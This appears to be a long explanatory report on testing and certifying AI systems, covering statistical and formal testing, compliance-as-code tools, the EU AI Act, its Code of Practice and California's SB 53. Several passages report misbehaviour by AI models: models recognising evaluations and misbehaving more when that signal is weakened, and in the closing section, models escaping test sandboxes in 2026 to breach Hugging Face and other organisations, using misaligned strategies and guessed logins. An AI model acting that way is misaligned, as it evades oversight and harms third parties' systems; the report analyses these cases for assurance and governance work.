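VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, has included networks of very different sizes. α,β-CROWN won it every year from 2021 to 2025. Some problems have used small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with five inputs and 300 neurons, where the tools check rules such as how the network must rate a distant, slow aircraft. Others have used VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where the properties concern tiny changes to the pixels of particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. Network size is a poor measure of difficulty, because a property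 about changes to one pixel of a huge network's input can be easier to prove than a property about changes to every pixel of a small network's input.

A proof that small pixel changes won't alter a pedestrian detector's answer is weak evidence that the detector finds pedestrians reliably. A detector that never reports anybody is stable, since no change to an image alters its answer. Even if the detector recognises the person in the original photograph, the proof covers only images that are almost identical to it. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a typical proof might allow each pixel to change by one or two steps. Nightfall can change a pixel by a hundred steps, and a pedestrian who moves one pace to the left changes many pixels by large amounts.

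Engineers cannot prove that the detector finds every pedestrian in every possible street image, because the proof would require a mathematical definition of an image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody has one.

The bank is in a better position because it can state precisely that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, must never raise an applicant's estimated risk. A tool can try to prove this for all permitted combinations of inputs, and any counterexample would be a pair of applicants a loan officer could examine. A proof would rule out one kind of unreasonable refusal, but it wouldn't show that the estimates are accurate. ISO/IEC treats statistical and formal methods as complementary, since statistical tests can explore far more varied conditions but can't guarantee that no failure exists.

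### What changes with language models

The credit model outputs a number and the detector outputs boxes, but the bank's customer-service chatbot uses a language model and can produce any text. A question about repaying a loan early has thousands of acceptable answers, and an answer can be correct except for one invented fee.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, the proposal for part 8 of the 42119 series, addresses systems whose output it calls "less bounded and predictable". It covers benchmarks, which score a model against criteria fixed in advance, and red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke failures. The document will describe what an assessment should cover but will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Comparability is one of the proposal's aims, but results may be hard to compare if one company tries 50 prompts and another tries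 50,000. Requiring companies to report the number of prompts would help readers interpret such differences.

Red teaming also can't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. If testers provoke 12 harmful answers in 200 attempts, it doesn't follow that 6% of customers will get one, because the testers chose their prompts to cause trouble. To estimate the rate, the bank needs to grade the answers in a random sample of ordinary conversations. If the grader, human or machine, misses one harmful answer in five, finding none in 3,000 answers supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

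#### Varying answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. If the chatbot invents a fee in 1% of its answers to a certain question, a single trial will miss the problem 99% of the time. Ten trials will catch it about 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 300. Those 300 trials are evidence about only one question. With a fixed budget, the bank should probably ask many different questions a few times each, and run hundreds of trials only on those where an error would be serious.

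Developers can switch off a model's random choice of words by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but its answers may still vary. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. They varied because the server processed requests in groups of different sizes, which changed the rounding in the calculations. After the engineers rewrote the calculations to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This lets an auditor repeat a test exactly, but customers will phrase the same question in different ways and may still get different answers.

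#### Contaminated tests

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test and can solve 60% of the remaining questions. It would score 72% on this test but 60% on new questions.

A model may score higher on a published test if its training data included the questions. Researchers can measure this effect by writing a new test of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did so in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems word for word tended to drop further, which suggests that memorisation partly explains the drop.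 Many of the leading models showed little or no drop, so a published test can be contaminated without making every score misleading.

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct remedy, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good, and each use of the test through a developer's servers may reveal them to the developer. Questions written after training ends avoid the problem for a while. Records of the training text, such as the hashes in Liu and Sharma's system, can be used to find exact copies of questions but not paraphrases. An easier remedy for the bank is to write questions about its own products that have never been on the internet.

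#### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule is valid only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use. A pedestrian detector can't distinguish images from a test track from those from a customer's car unless the images differ. A language model may be able to distinguish a test from real use, because test prompts are often tidier or more dramatic than real ones.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, so given a random test and a random real conversation, it rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Human judges reached 0.92. Newer models are probably at least as good as Gemini 2.5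 Pro.

The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, but a model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. In the same year, however, Anthropic weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of them. This suggests the original results were slightly too favourable.

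If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more of the same tests reduces the random error in the estimate but not the bias. Testers can make the prompts more realistic, for instance by using real conversations with the personal details removed. They can also ask the model which prompts look like tests, then compare its behaviour on those with its behaviour on the rest. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, since the model may notice clues that it doesn't mention when asked.

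## Automatic compliance checks before and after release

The bank retrains its credit model every month, so an auditor who visits once a year can't examine every version. But the bank can write some of its requirements as short programs that run whenever somebody trains, releases or changes the model. Engineers call this compliance as code.

### From a clause to a test

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases. A computer can't follow that instruction until somebody decides what to measure, which results are acceptable and what happens otherwise. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, made these choices for a gender check on a credit model:

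| Part of the check | Choice |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Examine the training data for gender bias (Article 10) |
| Metric | One gender's rate of an outcome divided by the other's |
| Threshold | At least 0.80 |
| Reason for the threshold | The American "four-fifths rule" of 1978 |
| Action on failure | Stop the training |
| Stored evidence | The result, the threshold, the time and a hash of the data |

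In simplified form, the program needs only a few lines:

```
ratio = lower_rate / higher_rate
save(ratio, threshold=0.80, time, data_hash)
if ratio < 0.80:
    stop_training()
```

The threshold needs a stated reason because the Act doesn't supply a number. The four-fifths rule comes from American hiring guidelines, which treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If this reason is recorded next to the threshold, a supervisor can ask whether a rule for American employers suits a European lender.

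Cilla Ugarte and colleagues store the rules and results in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. NIST, the US standards institute, developed this file format for security checks, and the US government's approval programme for cloud services requires it. The researchers added 16 fields for AI, including the reason for a threshold, the risk that a check addresses and the stage at which it runs. One rule can refer to both the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, so the bank needs to document a bias check only once.

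A failed check can add a line to the log, send a warning or stop the work. Stopping is the safest choice before a first release, but in a monthly retraining, stopping for a false alarm leaves the bank with last month's model.

### One gender check, three results

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran five checks on a simple credit model, using public data on 1,000 German borrowers. The first three examine the data before training, and the last two examine the trained model.

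| Check | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of the two outcomes | 0.429 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender ratio | 0.818 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio | 0.286 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's predictions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The text of the paper gives a different gender ratio, 0.787, which is below the threshold. It also reports that 35.16% of women and 27.68% of men had the outcome the researchers call positive. Since 27.68 / 35.16 = 0.787, these rates support the failing figure.

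The researchers don't state which outcome they count as positive, but their first check strongly suggests it is bad credit. A balance of 0.429 is 300/700, so 30% of the borrowers had the rarer outcome, which in this dataset is bad credit, and both gender rates are close to 30%. The four-fifths rule, however, compares how often each group gets the favourable result, which here is good credit.

| Outcome counted as positive | Women | Men | Lower rate / higher rate | Verdict at 0.80 |
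|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit | 35.16% | 27.68% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good credit | 64.84% | 72.32% | 0.897 | Pass |

Both rows describe the same borrowers, with the same gap of about 7.5 percentage points. The software stops the training if the bank counts bad credit, but the data pass easily if the bank counts good credit, as the four-fifths rule implies. The two ratios differ more when defaults are rare. If 2% of women and 1% of men default, the ratio is 0.5 for defaults and 0.99 for repayments.

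The 0.818 in the table matches neither calculation. According to the paper, the only risk from the data checks listed in the stored evidence concerns age, so the file records gender as a pass. The file also satisfied NIST's format rules, but those only require the right fields to be present. Readers can notice the conflict because the paper gives the rate for each group, and any such check should store those rates along with the ratio.

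The accuracy threshold is also very low. Since 70% of the borrowers had good credit, a model that approved everyone would reach 0.70.

To reduce the gender gap, the researchers gave each borrower a weight that made bad credit equally common among women and men in the weighted data. With the rates above, a woman with bad credit counts as about 0.85 of a borrower and a man with bad credit as 1.08. The gap in the model's predictions then fell to 1.2 percentage points. The weights dealt only with gender, so the age problem remained, and the researchers left it for another round before release.

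They also ran the tool on a model that outlines organs in CT scans, and it produced 37 results across age and gender groups. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the tool. The two trials show that the tool can produce evidence in a standard format, but no auditor or regulator took part.

### Governance-as-Code

The credit model gives every applicant a number, which makes it fairly easy to test. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) provides 43 checks for systems that generate text, such as the bank's chatbot. Some run before release and others while the system is in use.

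| Group | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | The base model's supplier has published a summary of its training data |
| Output monitoring | 5 | The advice doesn't depend on the customer's implied gender or age |
| Oversight | 7 | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Robustness | 9 | The system resists a required share of attacks |
| Risk registry | 8 | A change to the document index triggers a reassessment |
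| Logging | 7 | Each record names the article of the Act that it concerns |

The Act's phrase "appropriate level" has to become a number here too. For robustness, Paul and Nandy use this rule:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest decline the provider will accept, and the floor comes from published results for comparable systems. Suppose the bank claims that its chatbot resists 97% of attacks, tolerates a decline of two percentage points and sets the floor at 94%. The threshold is then 95%. The software stores all three inputs with their sources.

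The rule is easier to meet for a provider that documented weaker performance. If a competitor documented only 90%, with the same tolerance and a floor of 85%, its threshold is 88%. A chatbot that resists 89% of attacks would pass the competitor's check but fail the bank's. Performance can also decline gradually if the bank replaces the baseline after every release, because each release can score up to two points lower than the last until it reaches the floor.

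Bias in free text is harder to measure. Paul and Nandy ask the same question while changing only the customer's apparent age, income, origin or gender, then compare eight features of the answers, including caution, number of figures and frequency of hedging. In one chatbot, three of the eight varied significantly with the customer's apparent background.

That chatbot gives advice in a regulated field, and Paul and Nandy classify it as high-risk under the Act's entry on creditworthiness. They also tested a system that writes marketing texts. A team of lawyers and engineers had audited both systems by hand and found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the text generator. The 43 checks found the same twelve problems. For the chatbot, the manual audit took 72 hours and the automated one took 18, or 75% less. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had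 flagged.

Twelve out of twelve is a good result, but the sample is small. If the checks caught only 78% of such problems, they would still find all twelve about 5% of the time. Paul and Nandy don't report the number of false alarms, how long the checks took to write, or whether they wrote the checks before they knew what the auditors had found. If they wrote the checks afterwards, the match is much weaker evidence that the checks would find problems in another company's system.

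One of the eight findings shows how a check can hide a choice about what to measure. The team reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers. The software had to calculate how many reviews are needed to detect a 5% decline in quality with 95% confidence, and it flagged 50 as far too few. Fifty is only slightly short if the aim is to see at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, which takes 59 reviews. Measuring the share of bad answers to within five percentage points may take about 385. An auditor should check which aim the software's calculation was based on.

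Both papers give August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems. That date has since moved to December 2027 for credit scoring, but the change doesn't affect the papers' methods.

### Language models as document reviewers

Much of the evidence in a conformity assessment is written text, which these checks can't judge. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge it. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, some with deliberate violations of the Act. Three legal experts then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant), and ten language models did the same.

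The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.863 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624. It rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did and only 2% as less compliant. Leniency is the worse error for an auditor because it lets faulty systems through. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts.

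The experts often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement was 0.651 on a different scale, where 1 is also perfect agreement. They disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one expert rated 1 and the other two rated 5. Matching the experts' median is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that a model is right about the law, particularly as no court had interpreted these articles.

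The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But if the bank's file describes a check for duplicate loans that nobody carries out, even a model that reads the file perfectly won't detect this, because the document is its only evidence. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could word their documentation to get a more favorable assessment from the model.

Two papers from 2026 cover related tasks. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* provides test data for models that sort AI systems into the Act's risk levels. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* presents a tool that works out which requirements apply to a particular system.

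The compliance checkers now on the web are much simpler. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, and only two of the 12 use AI. The researchers ran six invented cases through the questionnaires and studied the 48 resulting reports. Most reports gave a risk level and a list of duties, but the advice often repeated the law without explaining who should do what. The tools covered data governance and cybersecurity less well than risk classification. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance.

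### What development teams do in practice

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how companies could build automatic compliance checks into their daily work. It found many designs and prototypes but few long-term trials in production.

One study found that even in 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers mostly logged ordinary figures such as training accuracy and seldom recorded fairness results. Another study, of 53,925 projects, found that tools for tracking experiments were far more common than tools for monitoring a model after release. Experiment tracking helps developers the same day, while monitoring often requires them to rebuild part of the system. Banks may differ from open-source projects because they have supervisors to satisfy, but the pattern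 is plausible for any team under time pressure.

False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose the bank runs 43 independent checks on each release, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%, so a team that releases weekly would have false alarms on about 18 releases a year. According to Nirujan and colleagues, repeated false alarms can cause teams to ignore or switch off their monitoring. The bank could let only its few most serious checks stop a release and have the others send warnings.

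The correct answer may also arrive late. The bank learns that a loan has gone bad only months or years after the model approved it. Until then, the software can track applicants' incomes and the approval rate, but it can't measure the model's errors on recent loans.

Two reviewers decided which full papers to include in the review, and their agreement was low (unweighted kappa of 0.28). They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a rather different set of studies.

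### When an update counts as a new system

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that, under the Commission's general guide to product law, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. A customer who makes the modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

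Paul and Nandy describe a borderline case in which a chatbot that advises on credit looks up its answers in an index of documents. Three weeks after the assessment, the team rebuilds the index with newer documents. The model's weights don't change, but the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. At 12,000 answers a day, that would mean 600 more such answers daily, if customers' questions resemble those used to measure the rate. The example is an illustration, but in their own test, three rebuilds in six weeks raised the chatbot's error rate from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions.

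According to Paul and Nandy, the rebuild isn't a substantial modification because the weights are the same. That reading is doubtful, since the definition concerns changes to the AI system, which includes the index. Schnurr includes new data sources and revised model instructions among the changes that can affect compliance. If the original assessment relied on an error rate of 4%, a rate of 9% could well mean that the chatbot no longer has an appropriate level of accuracy. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the question.

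Paul and Nandy are more convincing about the practical problem. The legal test depends on the effect of a change, which nobody knows until they measure it. Their software compares a hash of the document index with the one from the last assessment, so it detects every rebuild, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. The team therefore still needs the 500 questions to find out whether a change matters.

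If a system keeps learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes from a new assessment when the provider set them out in advance in the original assessment and the technical documentation. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. If the bank writes only that it will retrain the model every month, it might argue that any new version was foreseen. A more useful plan would name the data sources and set a maximum error for each group of applicants. Schnurr adds that even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

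### Three ways to keep an approval up to date

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) replaces occasional audits with automatic ones. ETSI is the European standards body for telecommunications. Its specification works in this order:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to the system.
2. It turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds, and records how often to measure each one. It must justify each threshold by the system's intended use.
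3. Software gathers evidence and compares it with the thresholds. An assessment starts on a schedule, after an update, or when a warning sign such as data drift appears.
4. The software reports the current status. If a check fails, the provider corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The provider can assess itself or give an outside assessor access to the results. A certification body could connect its software to the evidence and automatically renew or withdraw a "living certificate". This would be a large change from a certificate that stays valid for three years with yearly visits. The certifier would also depend on data from the provider's systems, and ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of that data.

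ETSI requires providers to state how uncertain each measurement is, which many dashboards omit. If software uses a language model to grade a chatbot's answers, the provider has to include the grader's errors in the stated uncertainty. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) earlier tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images. The ETSI document is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. ETSI also acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't prescribe continuous assessment.

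In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can release the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

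Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours, and its plan allows retraining on images from two new scanners if the software still finds at least 94% of tumours. A retrained version can go to hospitals at once if it finds 95%, but not if it finds 92%. Detecting heart disease is outside the plan, so the company must apply again to add it. The main difference from Europe's rule for the credit model is that an outsider has agreed to the limits beforehand, whereas the bank assesses itself and can both write and approve its own plan.

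Medical companies combine such plans with IEC 62304, a standard for the life cycle of medical software. The standard, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, requires more rigour if a failure could cause serious injury or death. For each change, the company must analyse the effects on safety, approve the change before making it, and repeat enough tests to show that the rest of the software still works. The standard helps companies trace who changed what and why, but it has no specific requirements for retraining a model, so the plan has to set the limits on performance.

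A plan also covers only the effects that somebody thought of. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms on the ward. An update covered by the first system's plan makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the alarms are stricter for patients with an estimated risk above 20%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 22% to 17%. That patient now gets less strict alarms, though nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new estimates. The combination may become less safe even though each system complies with its own plan.

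Under clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, the carmaker monitors a car's AI system after release, evaluates whether new information undermines the safety case and takes measures if it does. For example, the pedestrian detector might often miss people riding a new type of electric scooter. The carmaker could lower the maximum speed for automatic driving while its engineers collect images and retrain the detector. The changed system then goes through approval again, with an updated assurance argument, before it reaches customers' cars.

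Field monitoring can expose problems that nobody predicted, but only after people have encountered them. It also needs a way to identify cases where the detector missed a pedestrian but no accident occurred. One possible sign is a driver braking hard while the detector reports an empty road.

| Approach | What the maker fixes in advance | What leads to a new check | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
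| ETSI's continuous audit | Metrics, thresholds and frequency | A schedule, an update or a warning sign | The provider, an outside assessor or a certifier |
| FDA change plan with IEC 62304 | Permitted changes, tests and limits | Each planned change | The FDA accepts the plan, and the maker applies it |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | What to monitor after release | Information from the field or a planned update | The carmaker, before it releases the update |

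The bank can apply the change plan to its chatbot by running the 500 questions on the new index before customers use it, with a limit set beforehand. *Governance-as-Code* allows up to four hours for its fastest retest after a change. With 12,000 answers spread evenly over the day, four hours at the higher error rate would produce about 100 extra wrong answers, which a test before the switch would prevent. The bank still needs monitoring afterwards, because customers may begin to ask about products that the 500 questions don't cover.

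### Requirements without a number

The main objection to automated checks is that software can check only what somebody can measure. ETSI's method includes this limitation, since a source of requirements qualifies only if it supplies metrics or someone can derive them from it. COMPL-AI, an academic tool that scores language models against the AI Act, has the same limitation. *VERA* (2026) reports that COMPL-AI connects only 12 of its 18 technical requirements to public tests. Explainability is one of the difficult requirements because experts have not agreed on a technical definition.

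Software can also check only part of human oversight. The bank's software can count how many refusals a loan officer reviewed and how long each review took. If the officer approved 400 refusals in a row at six seconds each, something is probably wrong. But an officer who spends five minutes on each case may still agree with the model out of habit, which can't be detected from review times. If the bank reports only what it can measure, it may come to neglect the rest of oversight.

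Paul and Nandy reply that the numbers can at least be challenged. A human auditor also has to decide what "appropriate" means and may never write the decision down. Their system records every threshold with its source, so a critic can argue that the floor is too low or the tolerance too generous. They also accept that their eight measures will miss other kinds of bias, and that passing all the checks doesn't replace legal judgement.

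The reply is convincing where thresholds exist. Anyone with the rates for women and men can recalculate the gender ratio in the German credit data, find that the published figures conflict, and dispute the choice of outcome. It would be much harder to check or dispute an auditor's private impression.

It is weaker for requirements that never became a check, because a critic can't dispute a threshold that isn't in the file. It also depends on who can read the file. Under self-assessment, only the bank's staff may be able to read it, and a refused applicant will probably never see the thresholds.

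Providers can reduce the first problem by listing the unmeasured requirements next to the measured ones. The OSCAL extension by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues has a field that marks a check as automated, manual or a mixture. The bank could use the extension to record who judged whether loan officers review refusals properly, the date and the reasons. A supervisor could then question that person, or notice if the entry is empty.

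## General-purpose models: which standards reach them

The bank can write requirements for its credit model because it knows what the model is for, but the company that trained the language model behind the bank's chatbot didn't know a bank would use it. Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many systems. The same model may be used to explain a loan, summarise a medical record and look for weaknesses in a computer network.

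Most AI standards start from an intended purpose. The carmaker lists road hazards before it writes requirements for the detector, and the bank compares its loan records with the people who will apply. A developer with no particular use in mind lacks this starting point, and listing possible uses wouldn't help much. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 30 million tests to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of 1,000 uses, and it would still know little about uses not on the list.

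The order of work changes too. The carmaker decides what the detector must do and then trains it. Developers of large language models can forecast fairly well how much the average prediction error will fall with more computing power, but not which abilities will appear. They find these by testing during and after training, and users later add tools that let the model do more. The rules for these models therefore focus on dangerous abilities and how the developer manages them.

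### Four sets of rules

In late 2026, four sets of rules matter most for the leading developers.

| Rules | Training | Testing | Release and after | Who checks, and with what access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, document the training, protect the model | Evaluate the model | Reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The AI Office, which can demand documents and access to the model |
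| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Adopt a safety framework, run lighter tests at set points | Run full evaluations, normally with outside evaluators as well | Justify the release in a report, update it, report incidents | The AI Office reads the reports; outside evaluators test the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | The state's attorney general can sue; the law gives officials no special access to the model |
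| Developers' own frameworks | Set danger thresholds | Test against them | Decide whether the safeguards are sufficient | The company, and outsiders it invites |

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open models. They must also tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits, according to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The bank can use this information for its chatbot, but it gets no right to inspect the training.

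Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, have further duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists these duties as notification, risk assessment and mitigation, evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

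The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which has ten commitments. During training, a company following the Code runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. It also estimates when a future model will exceed the highest level of danger its models have reached.

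Before release, the company carries out a full assessment that must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

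The company then sends the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read some of the model's answers. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

These duties are much more specific than those in ISO/IEC 42001, but the company still decides how much risk to accept. It must make its danger levels measurable, justify them, and add a safety margin. A supervisor can dispute the justification, but the Code sets no numerical limit for models.

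The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Providers may rely on it to show compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that it gives no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. According to the Code's statement of objectives, on the Future of Life Institute's website, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

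The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and a regulation on how to use them took effect eight days later. It covers how providers must give officials access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine (the text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists now advises the office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

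SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards. Each must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general may learn that a company has ignored its framework only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

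Developers wrote such frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each links dangerous abilities to safeguards, and the company that wrote it can amend it. The Code and SB 53 make these documents more useful to outsiders, because a company that departs from its framework may now be breaking a commitment or a law.

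### Turning Commitment 8 into a checklist

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. To check for "clear responsibilities", an assessor must first decide what would count. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is meant to make that decision easier.

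The report interprets the commitment from its wording, the surrounding rules and its purpose, as lawyers usually do with EU law. It compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries, then recommends priorities. Its only detailed checklist covers Measure 8.1, on defining responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification.

Measure 8.1 is already fairly close to a checklist. It names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that is presumed sufficient under the Code. The table's second column summarises that arrangement for large companies, and the third lists evidence an assessor could request.

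| Responsibility | Arrangement the Code accepts | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | The committee's mandate and recent minutes |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to managers | A named person for each risk, and the record of a release decision |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who doesn't also run research or products | The job description and reporting line |
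| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The latest audit report and the board's response |

If a developer makes its head of research the chief risk officer as well, and no other executive does the monitoring, it fails the condition in the third row because the same person would both profit from a launch and judge its dangers. The developer could still argue that a different arrangement satisfies Measure 8.1, since the Code presents the listed one as sufficient but not compulsory. An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 would have less reason to object, because that standard requires top management to assign responsibilities but not to separate these roles.

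*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses similar questions, assessing developers' frameworks partly by whether they include a risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee. An assessor can find gaps in a document this way, but the audit team a company describes may have little influence. It would be better to ask when the risk officer last objected to a release and what happened next. The assessor should also ask who may stop a test that is already running, because a company could satisfy all four rows without deciding this.

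### Certificates and standards for these models

Some leading developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced one in January 2025 for its AI management system, but the announcement described policies, testing and oversight in general terms and doesn't show whether the auditors examined its training runs. Microsoft announced one two months later for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Copilot then relied on models trained by OpenAI, so the audit did not necessarily cover their training. Google's certification covers named cloud products.

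A customer who wants assurance about training should therefore ask whether the scope names model development, the computers used for testing, and research models that the company hasn't released.

The European standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act support the duties on high-risk systems, not those on general-purpose models. The closest to standards for general-purpose models are two unfinished parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, one on red teaming and one on systems that generate text. Both concern testing, so neither would cover how a developer should run a training project or when to stop it. For now, the Code serves most of the functions that a harmonised standard would.

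### Models that left the test environment

In 2026 several models broke into real organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

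Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally, and says its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

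The Code's most relevant rule on test environments is Appendix 4.4, which requires sandboxes (closed environments such as virtual machines) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights to the outside. A sandbox could keep the weights in by blocking large uploads but still let the model send the few kilobytes it needs to attack a website, which would leave other people's systems unprotected.

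Other parts of the Code fit the incidents better. Companies must reduce the risk of loss of control during development as well as after release, and may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A near miss that suggests the risks are unacceptable is a reason to reassess the whole safety framework. If the Code applied to these models, the escapes in May should probably have led to that reassessment.

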